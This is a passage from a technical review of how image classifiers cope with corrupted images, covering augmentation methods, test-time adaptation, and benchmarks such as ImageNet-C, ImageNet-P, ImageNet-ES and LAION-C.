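| Test images | Standard training | Gaussian noise | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96% | 94% | 87% | 97% |
| Shot noise | 68% | 92% | 83% | 78% |
| Gaussian blur | 73% | 79% | 82% | 88% |
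| Motion blur | 81% | 77% | 80% | 85% |
| Fog | 90% | 72% | 73% | 95% |
| Reduced contrast | 82% | 57% | 77% | 95% |

The pattern mostly fits, although noise training did not help with motion blur. The size of the effect varies between experiments. Yin and colleagues cite an earlier study by Ford and colleagues in which adversarial training lowered accuracy under the most severe contrast loss from 85.66% to 55.29%. In Yin and colleagues' tests, adversarial training lowered accuracy under reduced contrast by five percentage points, while noise training lowered it by 25.

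A further test, which used no noise, supports the account. Yin and colleagues filtered the high frequencies out of every image before it reached the network, so the network had to rely on the low ones. Accuracy rose from 73% to 89% under Gaussian blur, but fell from 90% to 82% under fog and from 82% to 69% under reduced contrast.

Frequency is not the whole explanation, because training on low-frequency noise did not protect a network against fog. Yin and colleagues tested this with "fog noise", random patterns with the same average strength as fog at every frequency. The network trained on it became less sensitive to low-frequency stripes, but its accuracy in the heaviest fog was 46%, compared with 74% for the standard network. It also did worse at every other severity.

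Natural images have most of their strength in the low frequencies, so a network may be able to ignore fine detail but not broad variations. This would explain why fog noise didn't help, but it is less clear why the noise did so much harm.

Training on some low-frequency changes does improve robustness. Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, fine-tuned a network on images with altered contrast. The network became more accurate on images with fog, frost or changed brightness, and lost no accuracy on clean images. It also improved on some kinds of noise but got worse on blur. Contrast changes and fog noise both act mainly on low frequencies, but a contrast change keeps the objects' shapes while fog noise lays random blotches over them. The effect of training evidently depends on how the altered images look as well as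 on which frequencies were changed.

### Broader augmentation

Training on any one corruption has side effects, so Yin and colleagues tried a more varied form of data augmentation, which means altering the training images to increase their variety. They used AutoAugment, an existing method that applies a mixture of geometric and colour changes that an automatic search had selected for accuracy on clean images. They removed its brightness and contrast changes because CIFAR-10-C tests those.

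AutoAugment still gave the best average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, at 86%, compared with 77% for standard training and 83% for noise training. On 12 corruptions of ImageNet photographs, it averaged 59%, compared with 51% for standard training and 57% for noise training. It was much less effective than noise training against noise, but it had no comparable weakness under fog or low contrast.

AugMix, which followed in 2019, applies several random sequences of such changes to the same photograph x. It then blends the results x₁ to x_k with each other and with the original:

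x_mix = m x + (1 − m)(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_k x_k).

The weights w are random and sum to one, and m, the share of the original image, is also random. The blend looks odd, but the object usually stays recognisable.

AugMix also trains the network to give similar confidence scores to an image and its altered versions. It does this by adding a consistency term to the training error, which grows as the scores move apart. Each version gets a list of scores, one per class. If M is the average of these lists, the term is the average over the lists p of Σ p log(p/M), which is zero only when all the lists are the same.

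DeepAugment produces stranger changes. It passes photographs through networks built for compressing or enlarging images, after randomly altering those networks' weights.

Saikia and colleagues compared these methods on ResNet-50, mainly using the mCE, the summary score of the ImageNet-C benchmark. AlexNet scores 100 on this measure, and lower scores are better.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Error on clean images | mCE |
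|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.9% | 76.7 |
| AugMix | 22.5% | 65.3 |
| DeepAugment | 23.3% | 60.4 |
| AugMix and DeepAugment | 24.2% | 53.6 |
| Two such networks, averaged | 24.0% | 51.9 |
| RoHL (two frequency experts, averaged) | 22.7% | 47.9 |

RoHL, their own method, revives the idea of experts but gives each one a range of frequencies instead of a single corruption. They fine-tuned the low-frequency expert on contrast changes and the high-frequency expert on Gaussian noise and blur. They trained the high-frequency expert with an extra penalty on the total variation of the first layer's outputs,

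Σ |x_{i,j+1} − x_{i,j}| + |x_{i+1,j} − x_{i,j}|,

where x_{i,j} is a filter's output at row i and column j. The penalty adds up the differences between neighbouring outputs, so it discourages the scattered false edges that noise produces. To combine the experts, RoHL simply averages their predictions. Saikia and colleagues also tried learned ways of merging them, but the improvement was too small to justify the added complexity.

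Some of RoHL's lead may come from training on changes that closely resemble those in the test, ImageNet-C, which includes Gaussian noise and reduced contrast. Tests on real bad weather are therefore more convincing. On objects cropped from traffic photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and sandstorms, standard training gave an average error of 23.5%. AugMix and DeepAugment together reduced it to 16.4%, and RoHL reduced it to 14.5%.

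The same concern applies to later methods. *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Regmi and colleagues, 2025) compared many combinations of augmentations on small images. One combination used random image changes, erased patches and added noise. On CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, it raised accuracy by 23 percentage points on the usual benchmark corruptions but by only 15 on a second set, which other researchers had designed to be less familiar. The score on the usual benchmark therefore overstates how well the training carries over to new kinds of damage.

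Siedel and colleagues' own method adds a million computer-generated images to the training data and repaints some of the images in the styles of paintings. Repainting makes the generated images less realistic by the usual measure but more useful for training. Siedel and colleagues suspect that it replaces flawed artificial textures while keeping the shapes, which are good. With other augmentations and longer training, the method reached 93.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and 74.9% on CIFAR-100-C, compared with 71.6% and 48.1% for standard training.

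On TinyImageNet-C, which has 200 classes, their best score was only about 50%, up from 25%. A vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet scored 55% on the same kind of test with no special augmentation, and 62% with their method. This comparison favours the transformer, because TinyImageNet consists of shrunken ImageNet photographs. But it fits a wider trend, described in *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026), of fine-tuning networks already trained on very large collections instead of training new ones from scratch.

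### Robustness that appears early and fades

Augmentation seems to leave the earliest layers mostly unchanged. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, attached simple classifiers to different layers of a ResNet-50 and measured how much each classifier's accuracy dropped under corruption. Training with AugMix augmentation greatly reduced the drop at later layers but hardly changed it at the first ones. This is surprising because Dodge and Karam got most of their improvement by adapting early layers.

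Yang and colleagues then compared how a smaller network, ResNet-18, responded to clean and corrupted copies of the same images at each stage of training. In the early layers, the responses were most alike near the start of training and became less alike as it continued, which they call robustness fading. This is probably because fine detail helps to classify clean photographs, so the early layers gradually learn to detect it.

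Two methods are meant to preserve the early robustness. The first freezes the early layers after a short time and continues training only the rest. The second trains normally for a while, resets the early layers to a saved earlier state, and then lets them change only very slowly. Neither adds parameters. Freezing raised a ResNet-50's average accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 42.5%, and resetting raised it to 43.1%. With stronger augmentation and an improved training recipe, resetting reached 46.5%.

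Their own checks cast doubt on the explanation. In ResNet-18, freezing the layers earlier made robustness, if anything, slightly better, even at epoch 0, when the layers' weights were still random. The benefit may therefore come from preventing the early layers from specialising in fine detail, not from preserving something useful that they learned at the start.

When combined with AutoAugment, both methods improved the mCE by about three points but lowered accuracy on clean images from 76.4% to 74.3%. On real street scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness, where the task was to label every pixel, the average improvement was less than one percentage point.

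*Suppress and Diversify* (2026), by the same group, describes another method. Between rounds of training, the method compares each filter's responses to clean and corrupted images, then keeps the more stable filters and replaces the rest with flipped or rearranged copies of those it kept. The table shows the mCE with and without this step.

| Network and training | Accuracy on clean images | mCE | mCE with the method |
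|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 75.7% | 76.7 | 72.4 |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 76.2% | 72.8 | 68.1 |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 80.7% | 66.5 | 61.5 |
| ConvNeXt, modern recipe | 84.0% | 53.6 | 50.7 |

Here AugMix has an mCE of 72.8, while Saikia and colleagues report 65.3 for the same method and network design. This difference is larger than the improvement from the new method, so small gains in this literature mean little unless one team trained all the networks in the same way. Even so, training aimed at corruption can still matter more than a better network. RoHL's score of 47.9 from 2021 is better than ConvNeXt's from 2026, although ConvNeXt is a newer design and much more accurate on clean photographs.

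*Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (2025) also proposes changing how training proceeds over time, with a method modeled on the way human vision develops. It reports better robustness without any training on distorted images.

### Adapting a network while it is in use

All the remedies described so far require someone to anticipate the damage, at least roughly, before the network is used. Test-time adaptation instead adjusts the network to the images it receives, without needing their labels.

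The simplest version changes only batch normalisation, which turns a filter response z into

γ (z − μ)/s + β,

where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the filter's responses, and γ and β are learned. Networks normally use values of μ and s from training. A method called AdaBN recomputes them from the incoming images. If low contrast halves all of a filter's responses, it also halves μ and s, so (z − μ)/s comes out the same as for clean images.

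Tent goes further and also adjusts γ and β. Without labels, it can't measure the network's errors, so it changes these values in small steps that reduce the entropy of the network's predictions, making them more confident. This works if confident predictions tend to be right.

Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026), in *Tempora*, tested nine such methods with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C at its highest severity. They also tested them under time pressure. The last column below shows the results when images arrive as fast as the unadapted network can process them and missed images count as errors.

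| Method | Accuracy with unlimited time | Processing time | Accuracy at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.2% | 1× | 18.2% |
| AdaBN | 31.7% | 1.03× | 30.8% |
| Tent | 42.9% | 2.4× | 16.6% |
| CMF | 49.1% | 4× | 11.5% |

CMF, a more recent method, more than doubles the network's accuracy when given unlimited time. At full speed it does worse than no adaptation, because it has time for only a quarter of the images. AdaBN adds almost no computation and keeps nearly all of its benefit at full speed, but under defocus blur it lowered accuracy from 17.9% to 15.1%.

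Stopping early can be even worse. When Sreeram and colleagues allowed only one second of extra computing time and then froze the network, accuracy on the remaining images fell to 0.1%, no better than guessing, for five of the six methods that adjust learned weights.

These tests are also easier than most real applications. The images came in batches of 64, all with the same corruption, and the experimenters reset the network before each new corruption. Someone who uploads a single blurred photograph gives the network far less to adapt to.

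Tent's reliance on confidence also makes low confidence a less reliable warning of a bad image. Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, found that the gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy tripled as Tent adapted the network to noisy CIFAR-10 pictures.

Adaptation combines well with better training. Saikia and colleagues found that updating the normalisation statistics lowered the mean corruption error (mCE) of a standard ResNet-50 from 76.7 to 62.2, and of RoHL from 47.9 to 41.2.

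How much test-time adaptation helps CLIP depends heavily on the method. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that average ImageNet-C accuracy rose only from 25.7% to 26.3%. *Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports 36.1%, 11.6 percentage points more than CLIP without adaptation.

Switching to a different network can improve accuracy more than adapting an old one. In *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie* (2026), a vision transformer with no adaptation averaged 56% accuracy over eleven ImageNet-C corruptions at the highest severity. The ResNet-50 in *Tempora* averaged less over all fifteen corruptions, even with the best adaptation method. With adaptation, the transformer's average rose to as much as 65%.

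## ImageNet-C: a standard benchmark for corruptions

Before 2019, most teams that tested networks on degraded images made their own test sets. Dodge and Karam used five kinds of degradation in 2016, Geirhos and colleagues used twelve in 2018, and their severity settings had little in common. A network could look robust because its makers had chosen mild corruptions or left out the ones it failed on. Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C to prevent this by giving everyone the same degraded photographs.

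### Fifteen corruptions at five severities

ImageNet-C applies 15 corruptions, each at five severities, to ImageNet's validation photographs, which makes 75 test conditions. The corruptions imitate problems found in real photographs and fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital processing. The last two columns show top-1 error averaged over the five severities. The ResNet-50 figures are calculated from AlexNet's errors and the published ratios between the two networks' errors.

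| Group | Corruption | Everyday cause | AlexNet error | ResNet-50 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian | low light | 89% | 71% |
| | Shot | light arrives as separate particles | 89% | 73% |
| | Impulse | errors in stored or transmitted bits | 92% | 77% |
| Blur | Defocus | missed focus | 82% | 62% |
| | Glass | a frosted window | 83% | 74% |
| | Motion | a fast-moving camera | 79% | 61% |
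| | Zoom | a camera rushing towards the object | 80% | 64% |
| Weather | Snow | snowfall | 87% | 68% |
| | Frost | ice crystals on a lens or window | 83% | 62% |
| | Fog | fog | 82% | 54% |
| | Brightness | changing daylight | 57% | 32% |
| Digital | Contrast | lighting, or the object's own colour | 85% | 61% |
| | Elastic | stretching of small regions | 65% | 55% |
| | Pixelation | enlarging a small image | 72% | 55% |
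| | JPEG | compression | 61% | 47% |

On clean photographs, AlexNet's error is 43.5% and ResNet-50's is 23.9%, so every corruption does some harm to both.

Hendrycks and Dietterich added random variation where they could. For example, each foggy picture has its own fog pattern. They saved all the pictures as lightly compressed JPEGs, so even the "noise" pictures have a little compression damage.

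ImageNet-C is for testing only. It measures how well a network handles corruptions it hasn't seen in training, and training on its 15 corruptions would instead show how well the network learns them. People handle unfamiliar distortions easily, such as a new Instagram filter. Researchers may train on other distortions, but they are supposed to say so if they train on the test corruptions. The benchmark includes four extra corruptions for use during development: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and changed colour saturation.

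Versions with smaller images, such as CIFAR-10-C, require much less computation. However, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018) reported in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, an early version of the ImageNet-C paper, that robustness on 32 by 32 pixel images did not predict robustness on larger ones.

### From error rates to one score

Let E_{s,c} be a network's top-1 error on corruption c at severity s. Its corruption error is

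CE_c = Σₛ E_{s,c} / Σₛ E_{s,c}^AlexNet,

where both sums run over the five severities. The mCE is the average of the 15 values of CE_c, usually multiplied by 100.

Dividing by AlexNet's errors is meant to put easy and hard corruptions on a common scale, but it also makes errors on the easy ones count for more. AlexNet's error is 56.5% under changed brightness and 92.3% under impulse noise, so one extra percentage point of error under changed brightness raises the mCE 1.6 times as much as one extra point under impulse noise.

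The relative corruption error subtracts the clean error first:

Relative CE_c = Σₛ (E_{s,c} − E_clean) / Σₛ (E_{s,c}^AlexNet − E_clean^AlexNet).

Its average over the 15 corruptions is the relative mCE.

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100 | 100 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
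| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9% | 66.4 | 84.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, clean error nearly halved and the mCE fell by almost a quarter, but the relative mCE rose slightly. To see how this can happen, take an invented example in which AlexNet averages 80% error on some corruption and ResNet-50 averages 61.4%. The ratio of the errors is 61.4/80, or 0.77. But the corruption has added 36.5 percentage points to AlexNet's clean error and 37.5 to ResNet-50's, a ratio of 1.03. ResNet-50 therefore makes fewer errors on the corrupted pictures because its clean error was lower.

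The example is close to the truth. Averaged over all 15 corruptions, AlexNet's error is 78.9% and ResNet-50's is about 61%.

The conclusion that robustness barely changed in these years depends on counting lost percentage points, which penalizes accurate networks because they have more accuracy to lose. If a corruption destroyed the picture completely, both networks would be wrong nearly every time. ResNet-50 would lose 76 points and AlexNet 56, giving ResNet-50 a relative corruption error of 1.35 even though no network could have done better. ResNet-50 keeps a larger share of its clean accuracy than AlexNet, about 51% compared with 37%, as ResNet-18 did in Borkar and Karam's tests. ResNet-50 did not reduce the number of pictures lost to corruption, but calling it "no more robust" than AlexNet is too strong.

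The networks in the lower half of the table improve on both scores. ResNeXt-50 is only one percentage point more accurate than ResNet-50 on clean photographs, but its mCE is 8.5 points lower. DenseNets pass each layer's output to many later layers, and ResNeXts process the image along many parallel paths. Hendrycks and Dietterich think this redundancy helps a network stay accurate when some of its features fail. Size also helped, as both larger versions had an mCE at least six points lower than their smaller counterparts.

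Cleaning up images before classification had mixed results. When Hendrycks and Dietterich ran a standard noise-removal program on every image, ResNet-50's mCE rose from 76.7 to 82.1. The program estimated the noise in each image and was supposed to leave noise-free ones unchanged, but it apparently smoothed away some of their fine detail. The losses on other corruptions outweighed the gains on noise. Evening out local contrast helped a little, lowering the mCE to 74.5.

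### ImageNet-P and flickering labels

Hendrycks and Dietterich also built ImageNet-P, which tests whether a network's prediction stays the same when the picture hardly changes. Each test item is a sequence of more than 30 frames made from one photograph. In some sequences the picture slides sideways one pixel at a time, and in others it slowly tilts, brightens or changes size.

The flip probability is the share of steps at which the network's top label changes. For m sequences of n frames each,

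FP = 1/(m(n − 1)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ [f(x_{i,j}) ≠ f(x_{i,j−1})],

where x_{i,j} is frame j of sequence i, and the bracket is 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they agree. In noise sequences the frames don't build on each other, so the comparison is with the clean first frame instead.

ResNet-18's prediction changed at 15.6% of the steps when the picture gradually changed size. Over 30 steps, that is between four and five changes, though a person would see the same object throughout.

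Stability and accuracy under corruption don't always go together. VGG-19 has a worse mCE than ResNet-18, but its predictions flip less often. The flip probability also doesn't measure whether the labels are right. A network that called everything "bottle", as AlexNet nearly did under heavy noise, would have a perfect score of zero. Flip probability is a useful second measurement, but it isn't enough on its own for choosing a classifier.

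### Do training methods imitate the test?

A researcher can obey the rule against training on the 15 corruptions and still train on something very similar. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained networks on pictures made by overlaying several shifted or rotated copies of a photograph. None of the training pictures had motion blur, but overlaid shifted copies look blurred, and the networks became much better at classifying motion-blurred pictures. Overlaying copies with altered colours didn't help.

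To measure the resemblance, they fed images to an ordinary trained network and used its last hidden layer as a summary of each one. If h(x) is the summary of image x, a transformation t has the average effect

F(t) = average over images x of [h(t(x)) − h(x)].

Two transformations are similar if they shift the summaries in similar ways. The distance from a training method to a corruption c is then

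d = min over a of ‖F(a) − F̄(c)‖,

where a runs over a large sample of the alterations that the method produces, and F̄(c) is the average effect of the corruption.

They use the closest alteration instead of the average one because a few good examples seem to be enough. In one test, they trained on a mix of impulse noise and motion blur and gradually reduced the share of noise. Error on noisy images stayed low until almost no noise was left in the training data.

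Mintun and colleagues then trained networks with 512 combinations of nine simple alterations and tested them on CIFAR-10-C. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, but not for brightness, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so networks trained on alterations closer to a corruption generally made fewer errors on it.

If resemblance explains much of the progress on ImageNet-C, the gains should shrink on different kinds of corruption. To test this, Mintun and colleagues created 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least like those in ImageNet-C, including checkerboard patterns, sparkles and several unusual kinds of noise. They set the severities so that an ordinary ResNet-50 had about the same error on both sets. They called the new set ImageNet-C̄, pronounced "C-bar".

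| Training of ResNet-50 | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C̄ | Share of the gain that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 65% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 13% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 60% |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 58% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 55% |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training pictures, lost nearly all its advantage. The methods that alter pictures in more varied ways kept more than half of theirs. (The two DeepAugment networks came ready-made and had somewhat different training, so their figures are less comparable.)

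The new corruptions don't seem to be harder in general. Mintun and colleagues also tested five networks whose robustness comes mainly from their design or from more training data, and these did not do consistently worse on the new set. A small vision transformer had an error of 41.1% on the new set, compared with 44.5% on ImageNet-C.

An average over ten corruptions also depends a lot on which ten are chosen. DeepAugment with AugMix cut the error on one kind of striped noise by 31 percentage points, but the error on "inverse sparkles" by only about two. If the designers had left out two of the ten corruptions, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have shown practically no improvement over standard training.

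The criticism is partly right. ImageNet-C scores exaggerate how well augmentation prepares a network for unknown damage, by a factor of about two for the best methods here, but a real benefit remains. Mintun and colleagues recommend using one set of corruptions for development and a clearly different set for the final test, as with any other data. The four extra corruptions in ImageNet-C are too similar to the main 15 for this.

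This problem also occurs outside image corruption. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2024) surveys 74 papers that measure an additional property such as robustness or fairness. In 62 of them, researchers tried to improve the measured score, but only 48 examined how this affected other scores.

### What a severity level means

Level 3 of one corruption can be far stronger than level 3 of another, as Becker and colleagues' PSNR measurements showed for noise and JPEG. Their full measurements show that the steps between levels of a single corruption are also uneven. The table gives the PSNR in decibels, where a lower value means the image is further from the original.

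| Corruption | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 28.1 | 27.2 | 26.7 | 25.5 | 24.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 22.3 | 19.0 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 10.6 |
| Glass blur | 23.5 | 23.7 | 20.9 | 21.3 | 20.8 |
| Frost | 12.4 | 10.6 | 9.7 | 10.3 | 9.8 |
| Elastic | 14.4 | 12.8 | 18.7 | 18.6 | 18.2 |

The mildest Gaussian noise changes the pixels more than the harshest JPEG compression. Noise gets steadily stronger from level to level, while frost hardly changes after level 2. Elastic distortion has its largest pixel errors at the two lowest levels, but these images may not be harder to recognise, because moving part of a picture sideways produces large pixel errors even when the object remains recognisable.

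Corruptions with the same name and level can also differ in strength. Becker and colleagues found this when they compared the "Gaussian blur" used in corruption benchmarks with the "Gaussian blur" in a test set for image quality. The benchmark designers wanted to stress networks, while the test set's designers wanted steps that people would see as distinct.

It is still fair to compare two networks on ImageNet-C, since both are tested on the same pictures. But this problem undermines comparisons between corruptions, as it did in the 2016 experiment. Dividing by AlexNet's errors doesn't solve it, because that adjusts for how hard each corruption was for one network from 2012, not for how much the corruption changed the picture.

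### Do synthetic corruptions predict real ones?

All the fog in ImageNet-C is computer-generated. Researchers have reached conflicting conclusions about whether a network that copes with it would also cope with real fog.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, were the most sceptical. They tested 204 networks under 213 conditions, some synthetic and some made of unaltered photographs. To separate robustness from general accuracy, they drew a trend line through the results of 78 ordinary networks. The line gives β(a), the accuracy we would expect on the new photographs from a network with accuracy a on the standard test. A network's effective robustness is how far it lies above the line:

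ρ = (accuracy on the new photographs) − β(accuracy on the standard test).

If networks that score 80% on the standard test usually score 68% on the new photographs, one of them that scores 70% there has an effective robustness of two percentage points.

Taori and colleagues found that robustness to synthetic changes at best weakly predicted robustness on unaltered photographs. Most of the special training methods had an effective robustness of about zero. Training on much larger and more varied collections sometimes helped, but the gains on new sets of photographs were small, about 2.1 points for one of the best networks.

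But their natural test sets contain few corruptions of the kind discussed here. One was collected a few years after ImageNet's test set by repeating the same process, another shows household objects in unusual positions, and others consist of video frames. Learning to ignore noise would not obviously help a network recognise an upside-down chair.

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, replied with a more direct test. They collected 1,000 photographs of 100 ImageNet classes by searching Flickr for the class names plus the word "blurry". Every type of method that had helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these photographs: larger networks, more training data, varied augmentation and network layers that relate distant parts of the image. Combining DeepAugment and AugMix gave the lowest error.

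They also found real-world changes for which augmentation barely helped. A network trained to recognise types of shop from North American street photographs had an error rate of 27% on similar photographs and 57% on French ones. The best augmentation method reduced the error on French ones only to 55%.

This study calls for some caution because its first author also created ImageNet-C, and its small sample of 1,000 pictures gives a margin of error of up to three percentage points. Still, the two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Mintun and colleagues propose that robustness carries over from synthetic to real changes when the two look alike. This could explain the different results, since artificial blur looks much like real blur but does not resemble a change in scenery such as French architecture.

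### Driving scenes in real bad weather

Weather is harder to simulate than blur, because the effects of fog and darkness depend on how far away objects are and where the lights are. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested simulated weather on segmentation, where a network labels every pixel.

They tested about 26 combinations of network design and size, from UNet, a convolutional design from 2015, to recent designs such as SegFormer, Mask2Former and InternImage. All were trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes photographed in ordinary weather in and around Germany. Each network labelled regions in Cityscapes pictures altered by the 15 synthetic corruptions at severity 3, and in real photographs from ACDC, a collection of similar street scenes at night and in fog, rain and snow. The score was the overlap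 between predicted and true regions.

Agnihotri and colleagues then calculated the correlation between the synthetic and real scores across the networks. A correlation of 1 would mean that the points lie on a straight rising line, and a correlation of 0 would mean that there is no linear relation.

| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | ACDC | 0.759 |
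| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

In a linear fit, networks' performance on synthetic snow accounts for 75% of the variation in their performance on real snow (the squared correlation), even though the two kinds of snow look different to a person. For fog, the figure is only 12%, but with so few networks, the true correlation, before squaring, could be anything from about zero to 0.6.

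The failure at night is unsurprising, because the brightness corruption makes pictures lighter. Surprisingly, synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did. The frost corruption lays a partly transparent picture of ice crystals over the scene. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that this may look similar to real fog to a network, but they didn't test this.

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable stand-in on average, so researchers need not photograph real bad weather. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) repeats the comparison within a larger benchmark and reaches the same conclusion. This conclusion seems too optimistic, even apart from the poor results for fog and night. Newer and larger networks tend to do better on all street scenes, corrupted or not, and this alone could produce a high correlation between scores on synthetic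 corruptions and scores in real bad weather. The trend-line method of Taori and colleagues would correct for this, but Agnihotri and colleagues correlated the uncorrected scores.

A high correlation also doesn't show how much accuracy the networks lose. If every network lost 10 points in synthetic snow and 30 in real snow, the correlation could still be perfect. Synthetic snow may therefore be good enough for choosing between two networks, but a carmaker needs photographs of real snowstorms to find out whether the chosen network is safe in one.

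### Photographs taken with a real camera

Corruption benchmarks damage finished digital images, but much real damage happens inside the camera. Three camera settings can brighten a photo, and each has a side effect. A higher ISO strengthens the sensor's signal but adds noise, a longer exposure lets moving objects blur, and a wider aperture leaves more of the scene out of focus.

Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, varied these settings on purpose. They displayed 2,000 ImageNet photographs on a large screen in a dark room and photographed the screen repeatedly, with the ceiling lamps on and off. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 pictures. The test half covers 27 combinations of ISO, exposure time and aperture, as well as the camera's automatic mode. The table shows accuracy on the 200 classes they used.

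| Network | Original files | Automatic exposure | All 27 settings | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3% | 32.2% | 50.2% | 80.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1% | 51.4% | 58.1% | 83.8% |
| OpenCLIP, large | 94.7% | 79.1% | 77.6% | 94.7% |
| DINOv2, large | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.6% | 94.2% |

ResNet-50 lost more than half of its accuracy when the camera set the exposure automatically. Its average accuracy across the 27 manual settings was higher, although some of those settings produced nearly unreadable pictures. Automatic exposure is designed to produce pictures that please people. Baek and colleagues found that the pictures networks classified best were sometimes so light that people would struggle to make them out.

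EfficientNet-B0, a network small enough for a phone, did better with the best camera setting than OpenCLIP did with automatic exposure, although OpenCLIP has about 120 times as many parameters. The comparison favors the small network because Baek and colleagues picked the best setting by looking at the test results, while a working camera would have to find a good setting without knowing the right answer. But the gap is so large that adjusting the camera looks like a serious alternative to training a bigger network.

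A glowing screen is also an unusual subject, since most objects reflect light instead of emitting it. This may be part of the reason automatic exposure did so badly. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025), from the same line of work, introduced ImageNet-ES Diverse, which has 192,000 pictures of objects that don't emit light. According to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), the pictures show printed photographs under six kinds of lighting.

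Baek and colleagues also tested whether training that helps on ImageNet-C helps with a real camera. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 in several ways and measured its accuracy on both sets.

| Fine-tuning images | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, with simple colour changes | 51.7% | 50.4% |
| The same, with AugMix and DeepAugment | 57.4% | 49.1% |
| Half of them retaken with the camera, no colour changes | 51.8% | 55.8% |
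| Half retaken, with colour changes, AugMix and DeepAugment | 57.9% | 53.7% |

Training with AugMix and DeepAugment raised accuracy by almost six percentage points on ImageNet-C but lowered it by about one on the camera pictures in ImageNet-ES. Training on camera pictures added five points on ImageNet-ES and almost nothing on ImageNet-C. Both results fit Mintun and colleagues' explanation, since each kind of training helped most on the test that resembled it. The five-point gain may not carry over to another camera, because training and testing used the same camera, room and screen.

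The loss of one point is small, and the fine-tuning used only about a thousand original photographs, so this is weak evidence that the two methods do harm. In the same paper, a ready-made ResNet-50 trained with both methods scored 61.4% over the 27 camera settings, 11 points more than the standard one. But according to Baek and colleagues, that model had also been trained on a larger version of ImageNet, so these figures don't show how much of the gain came from the augmentation and how much from the extra photographs.

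## LAION-C: testing models trained on images from the web

ImageNet-C is meant to test networks on damage they have not seen in training. But many of the best classifiers are now first trained on huge collections of web images, such as the 400 million captioned pictures used to train the original CLIP. Some of those pictures are blurred, noisy or heavily compressed, so a good score on ImageNet-C may only mean that a model has seen similar damage before.

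*LAION-C* introduced a benchmark of the same name in 2025 to avoid this problem by using artificial distortions that rarely occur online. The name comes from LAION, a series of public collections of captioned web images that have been used to train many CLIP-style models.

### Why ImageNet-C scores became hard to interpret

LAION-C reports a search of LAION-400M, a set of 400 million images, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms. The search easily found pictures resembling all four groups of corruptions. This shows that web-trained models have been trained on such damage, but not how much it helped them. Measuring that would require removing the damaged pictures from the training data, retraining the model and comparing the two versions.

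Scores on ImageNet-C have risen. In the team's tests, the models' average accuracy stayed near or above 60% as the corruptions became more severe. The ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and Dietterich tested in 2019 averaged about 39%.

Training sets have also kept growing. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained a network of seven billion parameters on a very large unlabelled image collection mixed with some ImageNet photographs. They report that accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs has plateaued in recent years. This makes corruption benchmarks more useful for telling the best models apart, provided the scores still measure what they were meant to measure.

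### Six artificial distortions

LAION-C applies six distortions at five levels. The last two columns give the main setting at the mildest and the strongest level.

| Distortion | What it does to the picture | Level 1 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | replaces each tile with a small photograph of similar average colour | 4-pixel tiles | 28-pixel tiles |
| Glitched | shifts random rectangles sideways and pulls the colour channels apart | 4 rectangles | 20 rectangles |
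| Vertical Lines | redraws the picture as short, bent vertical strokes | 224 columns | 60 columns |
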